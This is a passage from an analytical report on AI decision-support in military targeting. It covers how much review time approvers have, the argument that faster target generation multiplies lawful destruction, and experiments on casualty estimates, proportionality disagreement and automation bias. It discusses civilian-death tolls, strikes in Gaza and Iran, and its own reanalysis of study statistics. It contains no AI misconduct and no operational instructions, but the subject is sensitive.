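| 1 | 50% | 1,000 | 1 | 43 seconds |
| 1 | 50% | 5,000 | 1 | 9 seconds |

In the last two rows, every target must pass through a single approver's post. The time available for each decision depends more on how many people may approve a strike than on how fast the software is. If a force lets 20 officers approve strikes, each decision can take longer, but the approvers are then more junior and may apply different standards.

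Sorting also affects the time available to review each strike. Suppose the 20 people in the second row look at each of 5,000 proposed targets for one minute and keep 340, about the daily average in Iran. The first look takes 5,000 of their 14,400 minutes, leaving 9,400, or nearly 28 for each target they keep. A system that processes 5,000 targets a day could therefore allow about half an hour of review for every strike, or only a few seconds.

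Many of the first day's targets in Iran were probably deliberate ones that staff had studied in advance. If the 20 full-time reviewers in the first row had 30 days for those 1,000 targets, each target would get more than 14 hours of review. Several "targets" may also be parts of one air base that staff can review together. But targets arrive in bursts, so a crew with enough time per target on average can still have only four minutes when a convoy moves.

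All these figures are for the time available for review. Reviewers may not use it, and it helps only if they can find out something new. If every page of the file on the Minab school described a military building, an officer could study the file for 14 hours without learning that the building was a school.

### When lawful targets are no longer scarce

People who worry about rushed review assume that reviewers would catch more errors if they had more time. Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two Israeli law professors, argue that producing targets quickly could be harmful even if every approval were correct. Shereshevsky explains the reasoning in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

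The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armed forces have always left many such targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find them all. Decision-support systems make targets easier to find. If the other reasons for holding back are also weak, as they tend to be between bitter enemies, a force will attack more lawful targets, and destruction can grow enormously even if every strike is lawful.

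Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with software that produces 50 a day. Suppose that a force attacks them all, and that each strike kills two civilians, a number that every approver rightly judges proportionate:

100 × 2 = 200 deaths a year

50 × 365 × 2 = 36,500 deaths a year

The approver sees the same impact preview in both cases, "two expected casualties", and it would not show the running total. The Israeli military had a daily limit that restrained this total, but its commanders reportedly removed it in 2023.

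One premise of the argument can be challenged on legal grounds, because proportionality depends on the military advantage of each attack, and killing the ten-thousandth junior fighter may bring much less advantage than killing the hundredth. An approver who took this into account would start to refuse strikes as their number grew. The argument is strongest where approvers judge each strike as if it were the only one, or apply a fixed allowance, such as 15 civilians, instead of judging proportionality.

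Evidence from Gaza supports the premise that targets were once scarce, since the military turned to Gospel when its target list ran low. But other factors soon limited the bombing instead. One officer told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other sources mentioned American pressure and the fact that most homes were already damaged or destroyed.

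Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter proportionality rules for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if it is expected to cause more than a fixed number of civilian casualties, or allow civilian harm only when the target is of high value. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define, and that such rules could encourage fighters to hide among civilians. A casualty limit would also depend on the casualty estimate. Under the phone-based method, a strike on a house with 25 people in it could fall within a limit of five.

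Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory and leaves open whether armies in such wars would destroy much less without the software. They might attack as many targets as their staff could find, or bomb whole areas with less information. Strike logs could partly test this by showing whether there were fewer attacks on days when the software produced few new targets. B.'s account suggests that any drop may have been small. He said that on such days his superiors shouted for more targets, and the officers lowered the required score.

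## Experiments on how people respond to casualty estimates

Testimony from Gaza describes officers approving strikes that put many civilians at risk, but it can't show how much the casualty estimates influenced their decisions. An officer might have approved the same strike with a higher estimate, or with no estimate at all. Experiments can measure that influence by changing only the predicted casualties.

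### Five civilians or thirty

In the doctoral dissertation *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, Roblyer (2009) asked US military officers and civilian defence staff whether they would support an airstrike in a fictional war. The participants were volunteers from Air Force colleges, mostly students in mid-career or later.

Each participant read one of eight versions of the scenario. The target was a meeting of either two low-level insurgents or two of the enemy's deputy commanders. The strike would probably kill either 5 or 30 civilians, and US forces were either winning or losing the war. Everyone also read that the bomb would probably hit, that the casualty estimate was reliable, that there was no other way to attack, and that military lawyers considered the strike lawful and proportional.

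In the first experiment, 187 people read all the information in a fixed order before deciding. In the second, 180 volunteers could choose what to read about the target and the civilians, and could decide any time after seeing both the target and the estimate. The published statistics imply that Roblyer analysed the decisions of about 169 of these volunteers.

| What participants read | Approval, first experiment | Approval, second experiment |
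|---|---|---|
| 5 expected deaths | 72% | 74% |
| 30 expected deaths | 54% | 57% |
| Two low-level insurgents | 56% | 48% |
| Two deputy commanders | 70% | 84% |

Raising the estimate from 5 deaths to 30 lowered approval by 18 percentage points in the first experiment and 17 in the second. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance. The published statistics imply that the estimate explains about 4% of the variation in yes-or-no decisions in both experiments, after allowing for the other factors. The target's value explains about 2% in the first and 17% in the second.

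The estimate therefore influenced decisions in the direction the law would suggest, but most people would probably have decided the same way with either figure. Suppose that each participant has a fixed limit on acceptable deaths and that the groups are otherwise alike. In the first experiment, 28% would refuse the strike even at 5 deaths and 54% would still approve it at 30. Only the remaining 18% would change their decision:

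100% − 28% − 54% = 18%

The lawyers' opinion may have weakened the effect. A participant who reads that 30 deaths are proportional may feel that the matter is settled, whereas a real approver has to decide whether they are.

In the first experiment, Roblyer also asked participants to rate their leaning after every item, from −100 (definitely refuse) to +100 (definitely approve). The average was 64 just before the casualty estimate appeared. It fell to 31 among those who read that 5 civilians would die, and to −4 among those who read that 30 would. No other item lowered support nearly as much.

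This experiment comes close to comparing decisions with and without an impact preview, but it has no control group that was told civilians were at risk without being given a number. Even the lower estimate halved average support, so part of the drop may come from learning that the strike would kill any civilians at all.

### When the war is going badly

Roblyer expected people to judge the same strike differently depending on whether their side was winning. The idea comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They found that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take risks when they face a loss. For example, someone who prefers a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100 may still risk losing $100 on a coin toss to avoid a certain loss of $50.

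Commanders who are losing may see calling off a strike as accepting defeat, and may gamble on an attack that could change the course of the war. When they are winning, they can let the target go and still expect to win, so the civilian deaths look avoidable.

Roblyer combined this idea with a model in which people keep a running tally as they read. Each piece of information moves the tally towards approval or refusal, and they stop reading and decide when it reaches a threshold. A casualty estimate that appears late could therefore have no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approver starts at 20 and adds 50 on learning that the target is a pair of deputy commanders, reaching 70. If losing the war has lowered the approval threshold to 60, they approve the strike before reading the casualty estimate. If the threshold is 80 because the war is going well, they read on, and an estimate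 of 30 deaths might cut the tally to 10.

Across all the scenarios, whether participants read that they were winning or losing made no clear difference to their final decisions. But Roblyer reported a difference in the hardest case, a strike on the deputy commanders with 30 expected deaths. In the first experiment, 75% of those who read that they were losing approved this strike, compared with 54% of those who read that they were winning.

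This result is less certain than the dissertation suggests. The statistics imply that only about 56 people faced the hardest case. If half of them were in each group, roughly 21 of 28 people approved in one group and 15 of 28 in the other. A conventional 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 3 percentage points in the opposite direction to 46 in the expected direction. Roblyer reports strong statistical significance, but the test has two degrees of freedom, and a comparison of two groups should have one. The test may have compared the two averages with zero rather than with each other.

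The second experiment barely reproduced the effect. On a scale from −10 to +10, average support in the hardest case was 5.25 among participants who were losing and 5.04 among those who were winning. The two groups' yes-or-no decisions did not differ significantly.

Even if the effect is real, attitudes to risk may not be the cause. Killing two deputy commanders could be worth more to an army close to defeat than to one close to victory. A participant who reasoned this way would give more weight to the military advantage, which a proportionality judgment allows, and might not care any less about the civilians. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

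The pattern reversed when the strike would kill 30 civilians to reach two low-level insurgents. In the second experiment, 25% of the losing participants approved this strike, compared with 38% of the winning ones. Roblyer calls this case the "Fool's Bet" and suggests that angering local people and allies for so little gain is too risky for a losing army. But only about 41 people faced this case, so the difference comes to about three people.

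Some participants may also have missed or doubted the news about the war. In the first experiment, 96% recalled the casualty estimate afterwards, but only 78% recalled whether US forces were winning. Most of those who got this wrong had read that their side was losing. Reading a paragraph is a weak substitute for living through months of setbacks, so the effect could be stronger in a real war.

In the hardest case of the second experiment, participants who were losing opened an average of 3.6 of the six items about civilians, while those who were winning opened 4.9. The losing group also decided faster, in 215 seconds rather than 247. If this held in practice, commanders under the most pressure would look least closely at the preview. More than 90% of all participants opened the information about the target first, though this may be because it was at the top of the menu.

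### Real attacks in the second Intifada

Roblyer looked for the same pattern in Israeli military operations during the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. His data cover 2,307 days up to December 2006, during which, by his count, Israeli operations killed 1,915 Palestinian civilians. He treated Palestinian attacks in Jerusalem, Tel Aviv and Haifa over the previous three days as a sign that Israeli leaders felt they were losing.

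Each such attack was followed by about 20% more Palestinian civilian deaths a day, raising the expected number on an otherwise average day from 0.73 to 0.87. Civilian deaths were also about 45% higher for each high-value person Israeli forces killed in a targeted operation that day. Roblyer concludes that Israeli leaders were less sensitive to civilian harm after attacks on major cities and when the target was valuable.

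A change in the number of Israeli operations could also explain the pattern behind Roblyer's first conclusion, and he had no record of how many took place each day. If Israeli forces launched twice as many raids after a bombing and took the same care in each, civilian deaths would double even if leaders weighed them no differently. His model partly accounts for this by including the number of militants killed. But he also had no casualty estimates or records of refused strikes, so the analysis can't show how an estimate affected a decision.

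### How many deaths experts accept

Roblyer's participants could only approve or refuse a strike with a given casualty estimate. Asking people how many civilian deaths they would accept shows how much their limits differ. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of such judgments. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialized in the law or ethics of war, 234 US and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. They judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two military scenarios.

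The researchers assessed the answers for convergence (how closely people agreed with each other), sensitivity (whether they responded to facts that should matter, such as the value of the target), and robustness (whether they resisted irrelevant influences on their judgment).

The academics and officers were sensitive to the relevant facts and understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract, but they did not reach reasonable agreement on how to apply it. Laypeople were less sensitive to the facts. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers.

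These results are compatible with Roblyer's. Suppose that three officers have the following limits on expected civilian deaths.

| Officer | Limit for a minor target | Limit for a major target | Decision on a major target with 20 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | Refuse |
| B | 5 | 30 | Approve |
| C | 20 | 100 | Approve |

All three accept more deaths for a more important target and will refuse a strike if the estimate is high enough, so each responds sensibly to the estimate. But for the major target, C would accept more than twelve times as many deaths as A.

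A more accurate preview would not resolve the officers' disagreement. If better weapon data corrected the estimate from 20 deaths to 25, none of them would change their decision. If the correct figure were 40, only B would. An accurate estimate helps each officer apply their own limit, but it does not determine what that limit should be. A shared casualty threshold could make their decisions more consistent, but someone would still have to choose it.

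Statman and colleagues conclude that the disagreement casts doubt on the protection civilians receive, even from armies that try to follow the law. Whether a strike goes ahead may depend on who is on duty. Co-author Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan said of the acceptable number of civilian casualties, "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

Some of this disagreement may be legally acceptable. Bohrer argues in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels* that reasonable commanders often weigh the same facts differently, and that the law deliberately leaves them discretion instead of setting a fixed limit. This would justify a difference between limits of 20 and 25 more easily than one between 8 and 100.

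Some scholars draw practical conclusions from the disagreement. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute wants the law to focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the study, questions whether experts can offer useful guidance in real cases and proposes looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with character. Neither approach would give an approver a number to compare with the estimate.

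### Lawyers, facts and politics

Political views may explain part of the disagreement. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) describes an experiment in which 331 Israeli lawyers and law graduates judged a plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The 16 versions of the plan combined four purposes with four levels of risk to the rights and lives of others. The researchers described each level of risk in words, without a casualty estimate.

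The lawyers responded to some of the relevant facts. They were 20 percentage points more likely to judge a plan proportional if it was meant to prevent an attack rather than punish one. Moving the targeted car out of an urban area, which reduced the danger to bystanders, added 24 points. Describing the attack to be prevented as severe made no clear difference, and neither did replacing the car with a motorcycle, although this made an uninvolved passenger's death less likely.

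Political views made a larger difference than any of these changes. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that 91% of people with hawkish views on the Arab-Israeli conflict would judge a plan proportional, compared with 78% of those in the centre and 52% of those with dovish views. They found no sign that hawks and doves responded differently to changes in the facts. The researchers could not assign political views at random, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the gap.

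A stricter legal test lowered approval, as extra conditions usually do, but it did not make the lawyers more responsive to the facts or narrow the political gap. About three-quarters of the lawyers found the balance between military benefit and harm acceptable, but only about half also agreed that the goal was worthy, that the plan would work, and that it was the least harmful practical option. A checklist for approvers could likewise reduce the number of strikes without reducing disagreement among approvers.

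Telling people what others think may not change their own judgments. PsyPost describes later research in which people on the political left and right accepted different levels of civilian casualties, even during the Israel-Hamas war in late 2023. When told that their own political group mostly accepted or mostly opposed such casualties, participants changed their beliefs about the group but not their own judgments. Nothing in the summary indicates that the participants were people who approve military targets, who might respond differently to a superior's view.

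### Does a number narrow the judgment?

Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, warns against relying more on calculation, which might seem a reasonable response to all this disagreement. Dorsey traces "quantification logics" in targeting from the Vietnam War to current AI systems, and argues that relying too heavily on computer models can displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires, which could make civilian harm seem normal. Dorsey also argues that attackers must exhaust their precautions before and during the proportionality assessment, and need a fuller understanding of civilian harm.

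In the invented strike on the radio office, the approver sees an estimate of two casualties at night. The estimate doesn't include the loss of the bakery, which may be the only one in the district, or the families who might leave the street afterwards. An approver who compares only the two casualties with the value of silencing the radio network may never consider these harms.

The main reply to Dorsey is that harm is easier to ignore when it isn't expressed as a number. A warning that "civilians may be present" applies to almost any strike in a city, so approvers may learn to disregard it. The warning is also the same whether 5 people are at risk or 30. In Mosul in 2017, the general approved a strike without any estimate and expected the damage to stay on one floor. Investigators can also compare a numerical estimate with the result, and a commander who approved a strike with 30 expected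 deaths can't easily claim to have expected none.

Roblyer's experiments support part of this reply, because people who saw a higher number were less likely to approve. But he did not test whether people pay less attention to civilians when they see no number. Dorsey's claim also remains untested. To test it, researchers could tell all participants about the bakery and the displaced families, give only half of them a casualty estimate, and see whether that half gave less weight to the other harms.

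Experts given the same scenario disagreed about how much harm was acceptable, which supports Dorsey's view that calculation can't replace judgment. But the disagreement also shows the risk of relying on judgment alone. Without a common estimate, approvers may disagree about how many people a strike will kill as well as how many deaths would be too many.

### What hypothetical strikes leave out

None of these experiments compares approval rates with and without an impact preview, although such a study may exist. A simple study could tell one group only that the strike will probably kill civilians and give another group the casualty estimate. In the table below, the results for the group with an estimate come from Roblyer's first experiment, and the figure for the group without one is invented.

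| Information shown | Approval when 5 deaths are expected | Approval when 30 deaths are expected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Civilians will probably die" | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| The estimate | 72% | 54% | 63% |

In this example, the preview doesn't change the average approval rate, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that it had no effect. But it shifts approvals from the more harmful strike to the less harmful one. If there were 100 proposals of each kind and every estimate was correct, the expected deaths would fall from 2,205 to 1,980:

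without the estimate: 63 × 5 + 63 × 30 = 2,205

with the estimate: 72 × 5 + 54 × 30 = 1,980

The participants also knew that nobody would die. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* suggests that facts would plausibly matter more, and political views less, in real decisions than in its experiment. This is a reasonable guess, since real consequences give people a reason to study the details. But fear, loyalty to nearby troops and pressure from superiors could lead people to give the facts less weight, and a short questionnaire reproduces none of these.

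Roblyer's choice of 5 and 30 deaths makes an effect easier to detect but leaves out the smaller differences planners often deal with. For example, moving the aimpoint away from the bakery cut the daytime estimate from six casualties to two. His participants also saw only one way to attack and could not choose a smaller bomb or wait until night, so the experiments don't show whether a preview helps people find a less harmful option.

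His participants also read that the estimate was reliable, whereas a real one may rest on old population data. Danielson (2024) notes that uncertainty can affect moral judgments, but that earlier research left unclear how it would do so in wartime. An officer who sees "between 0 and 30 deaths" might plan for 30, or might feel justified in hoping for none.

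## Experiments on advice from algorithms

In the experiments on casualty estimates, researchers changed the number of expected deaths but not the source of the estimate. Other researchers have kept the information the same and changed whether it comes from a person or an algorithm, or have deliberately given people wrong advice. Their results seem to conflict. Participants distrusted the algorithm in one study and made errors by following it in others. In another study, the algorithm's labels made no measurable difference.

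In most of these experiments, participants judge whether a person or an aircraft is hostile, not how many civilians a bomb would harm. The results are therefore evidence about AI advice in general, and only indirect evidence about impact previews.

### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* is the study that most closely resembles a real strike approval. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published it in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system for military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Some participants received intelligence about a proposed strike from the software, and others received it from human intelligence officers.

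Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler thought beforehand that the result could go either way. Their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggests that people might defer to software because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because software has limitations and it is unclear who answers for its mistakes.

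Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from an algorithm, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. This difference disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

The extra detail came from "explainable AI" features, which show users what a recommendation is based on. According to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), these features also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader who summarized the paper in the comments there says each scenario in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data. The reader also says that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy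 approved more strikes. This second-hand finding resembles the gap between hawks and doves among Israeli lawyers.

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives approval rates or effect sizes, so the gap could be large or modest. If the participants formed four equal groups of about 500 and each person judged one strike, a gap of about six percentage points between two groups would be statistically significant. A gap that small could matter over thousands of strikes, but it would not mean that soldiers generally refuse to rely on software.

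The task resembled a real approval in that the participants served in the military, the screen imitated a working system, and the strikes they were asked to approve varied in expected harm to civilians. But the participants knew that nobody would die, and many of them may never have approved a real strike. Another commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether people behaved differently because researchers were studying them. Such an effect could help explain the contrast with the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza, though officers there were also under orders to rely on the list.

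The finding of no automation bias means only that participants did not show higher approval for the software than for the human analysts. This comparison would not reveal whether participants trusted both sources far too much.

### Why lower approval is not the same as better judgment

An approver who refuses more strikes is more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose staff propose 100 strikes, of which 60 are sound and 40 are not, perhaps because the target is a civilian. Approvers approve 70 when a human analyst presents the strikes, but only 60 when software presents the same ones. The table shows two ways this could happen. A right decision is approving a sound strike or refusing an unsound one.

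| Source and reaction | Sound strikes approved | Unsound strikes approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analyst | 50 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 70 |
| Software, and approvers catch more errors | 50 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 80 |
| Software, and approvers reject more good advice | 40 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 60 |

In both software cases, approval falls from 70% to 60%, but approvers make ten more correct decisions in one case and ten fewer in the other. A researcher who records only approval rates can't tell which happened.

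The finding about explanations has the same problem. If more detail leads approvers to accept more of the software's proposals, the additional strikes could be sound or unsound. Detail can help an approver find an error or make the error more convincing. For example, an approver would have less reason to doubt a wrong target if three outdated records agreed on it.

Distrust of software can also be justified. An officer who gives software less weight than human analysts is not showing algorithm aversion if the analysts make fewer mistakes. To measure judgment, researchers need cases with a known right answer. Such cases are possible for the identity of a target but much harder to find for proportionality, where even experts who share the same facts disagree.

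### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, a task with a right answer: deciding whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants compared each picture with a guide to the aircraft's features. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds.

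After each answer in the test, participants usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and had to keep their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong about half the time.

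Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often on the human analyst's advice when the adviser was described as well tested, and on the AI's advice when the adviser was described as still in testing. Describing the AI as well tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores had about a 20% chance of changing their answer in response to AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

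However, the measure counts every change of answer equally, whether the AI's advice corrected a mistake or led someone to abandon a right answer. The curve therefore shows who is most willing to change their mind, not necessarily who relies on AI too much. The top of the scale also represents few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

The 23% also includes rounds in which the advice matched the first answer, so participants had no reason to change it. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the advice will contradict the first answer in about half the rounds, however skilled the participant is. If nobody changed an answer that the advice confirmed, the rate when the advice contradicted them was:

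0.23 ÷ 0.5 = 46%

This task is quite different from approving a strike. It resembles the work of a junior operator who identifies an object before anyone proposes attacking it, and it involves no bystanders, choice of weapon or commander. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

### West Point cadets and the public

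In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but the paper's percentages in the table below measure different things. The "easier rounds" are the five in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against the guide.

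| What participants did | Public | Cadets | Share of which rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer | 23% | 14% | All rounds with advice from an AI or a person |
| Changed their answer (a different figure in the text) | 11.6% | 6.5% | Unclear |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% | Easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong |
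| Rejected right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The fourth row is the best measure of how often people follow an algorithm that is wrong. The figures in the third row are about half as large because the researchers divided the same mistakes by a total that includes rounds with correct advice. The paper does not explain why it has two sets of figures for changed answers, but in both, the cadets' rate is roughly 60% of the public's.

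The last row seems to show that people reject right advice much more often than they follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues draw this conclusion, but their count probably includes many people who rejected nothing. They classify a round as a rejection if the advice was right and the participant did not change their answer. They write that they kept only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but the number of rounds suggests otherwise. Each person had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in about four-ninths of them:

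702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

The advice would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these, or 780. The paper reports 1,592 rounds for the public, close to the full number. The cadets' total of 516 is also close to their full number, which would be about 524. The 45% therefore appears not to be a rate of algorithm aversion, because the rejections seem to include people who identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer when the advice confirmed it.

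The same mixture would make the rates of following wrong advice too low. If a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, there was nothing to change. Suppose that first answers in the test were right as often as in practice, which was 52% of the time for the public and 77% for the cadets. The share of right answers that people gave up on wrong advice would then be roughly:

public: 18.2 ÷ 0.52 = 35%

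cadets: 8.3 ÷ 0.77 = 11%

These are rough figures, but they suggest that the cadets' advantage may be larger than the paper reports.

The cause of that advantage is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, and people who can see that a piece of advice is wrong have less need to be sceptical of advice in general. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and experience with AI, but they could not adjust for every difference between the groups. The cadets were nearly all American university students in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

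The cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public's two rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response would be sensible in real life, but it didn't help in the experiment because the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other one.

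Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

### A robot that gave random advice

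Participants followed bad advice much more often in a simulated drone task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 university students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

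In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Every picture had a symbol, either a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants answered from memory which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence. A robot then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile.

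The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its advice was random. It contradicted their answer in half the rounds, whether they were right or wrong.

| Result | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot contradicted them | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after a contradiction | 53.8% | 41.3% |
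| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer after a contradiction | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Because there were only two possible answers, the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a right one. The students were right 72% of the time, so the robot was wrong in about 72% of the rounds in which it contradicted them. Changing an answer therefore usually meant giving up a right one.

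The fall in accuracy applies only to rounds in which the robot contradicted the participant. When the robot agreed, participants almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy hardly changed. Over all 12 rounds, accuracy fell by roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group. This is still a serious loss, since participants would have done better without advice.

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. They argue that people might have noticed that the robot was faulty, since it contradicted them half the time. But this would have been hard to notice in 12 rounds. A good adviser that was right 90% of the time would have contradicted a typical student about four times:

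12 × (0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9) ≈ 3.9

Six or more contradictions would have occurred by chance for about one student in six, so six were only a weak sign that something was wrong.

The participants also could not look at the symbol again, so their only evidence against the robot was an uncertain memory. On average, they were about 55% confident in their first answers. Those who kept their answer after the robot contradicted them had been 66% confident, while those who changed it had been 49% confident. A person who is unsure and believes that a machine is better at the task has good reason to follow it, so following the robot was not clearly automation bias. The participants' mistake was believing in the robot's ability without evidence, and those who rated it as more intelligent were more likely to change their answer.

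The robot's appearance mattered little. The students reacted similarly to a life-sized robot in the room and to a projection of it. Online, participants reversed 68% of the answers that a humanlike robot contradicted and 65% of those contradicted by a plain machine that gave its answers in a text box. The result therefore doesn't depend on a humanlike appearance, which targeting software lacks.

Holbrook and colleagues write that the task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". The participants were not soldiers, had to remember symbols, and saw no estimate of how many people the missile would kill. But the task resembles many approvals in an important way, because participants had to decide without being able to verify the advice or learn afterwards whether it had been right.

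### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian researchers found almost the opposite with officer cadets who could see the target themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked participants to act as a gunner who controls a weapon from a shelter and protects soldiers 500 metres away. In 2024, 54 cadets watched clear video clips, and another 27 watched a darker, blurred version.

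Each participant saw 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a person took out a rifle, a pistol, a camera or a phone, and the participant decided whether to shoot. The right decision was to shoot only if the person had a gun. Some clips had a text label on the screen that imitated the output of image-recognition software and could be right or wrong. The other clips had no label.

| Label | Right decisions, clear video | Right decisions, blurred video |
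|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The labels had no statistically significant effect in either version. With blurred video, participants did slightly better with wrong labels than with right ones, probably by chance.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If each decision is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of replacing a wrong label with a right one runs from about 5 percentage points worse to 11 better with clear video, and from 15 worse to 9 better with blurred video. These results are compatible with a label preventing one mistake in every 12 decisions, which would be valuable in combat.

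Participants also made many mistakes that correct labels could have prevented. One of the cameras had an unusual shape, and participants often mistook it for a weapon. According to the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing fell from 94% when the person held the rifle to 32% when they held this camera, even in clear video. At that rate, about two in three participants would have shot the person holding the camera. The researchers did not test separately whether correct labels helped more in these clips.

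Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that people ignored the labels because they trusted their own eyes. When asked afterwards about clear clips with correct labels, participants most often said the labels had not affected them. Fewer said this about blurred clips. Many also said they stopped trusting the software after noticing its first mistake. Since half the labels were wrong, most participants probably noticed a mistake early.

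This task included the decision to use lethal force, and the participants were training to become officers. But they made that decision as a gunner looking directly at one person, not as a commander reading a file. They had to determine whether the person was hostile, and did not have to weigh harm to anyone nearby.

### The studies compared

The table below puts the main results together. The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable, because the studies counted different things.

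| Study | Participants | Decision | Could they check the advice? | Did they answer before seeing it? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or refuse a strike | More so when the software gave details | No | Lower approval when the source was software; more detail closed the gap |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Only in the easier rounds | Yes | Changed 23% of answers after advice, right or wrong |
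| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Yes, in the rounds used here | Yes | Followed wrong advice in 8.3% (cadets) and 18.2% (public) of rounds where it was wrong |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students and 423 online participants | Enemies or civilians, then whether to fire | No | Yes | Reversed 58.3% and 67.3% of answers that the advice contradicted |
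| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 54 and 27 officer cadets | Shoot or hold fire | Yes, by watching the video | No | No significant effect of right or wrong labels |

Part of the gap between the 23% in the nine-country survey and the 67% in the online drone task comes from how the researchers counted. If the survey had counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, its rate could have been as high as 46%, which could have narrowed the gap from 44 percentage points to as little as 21.

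### Why people followed the advice in some studies but not others

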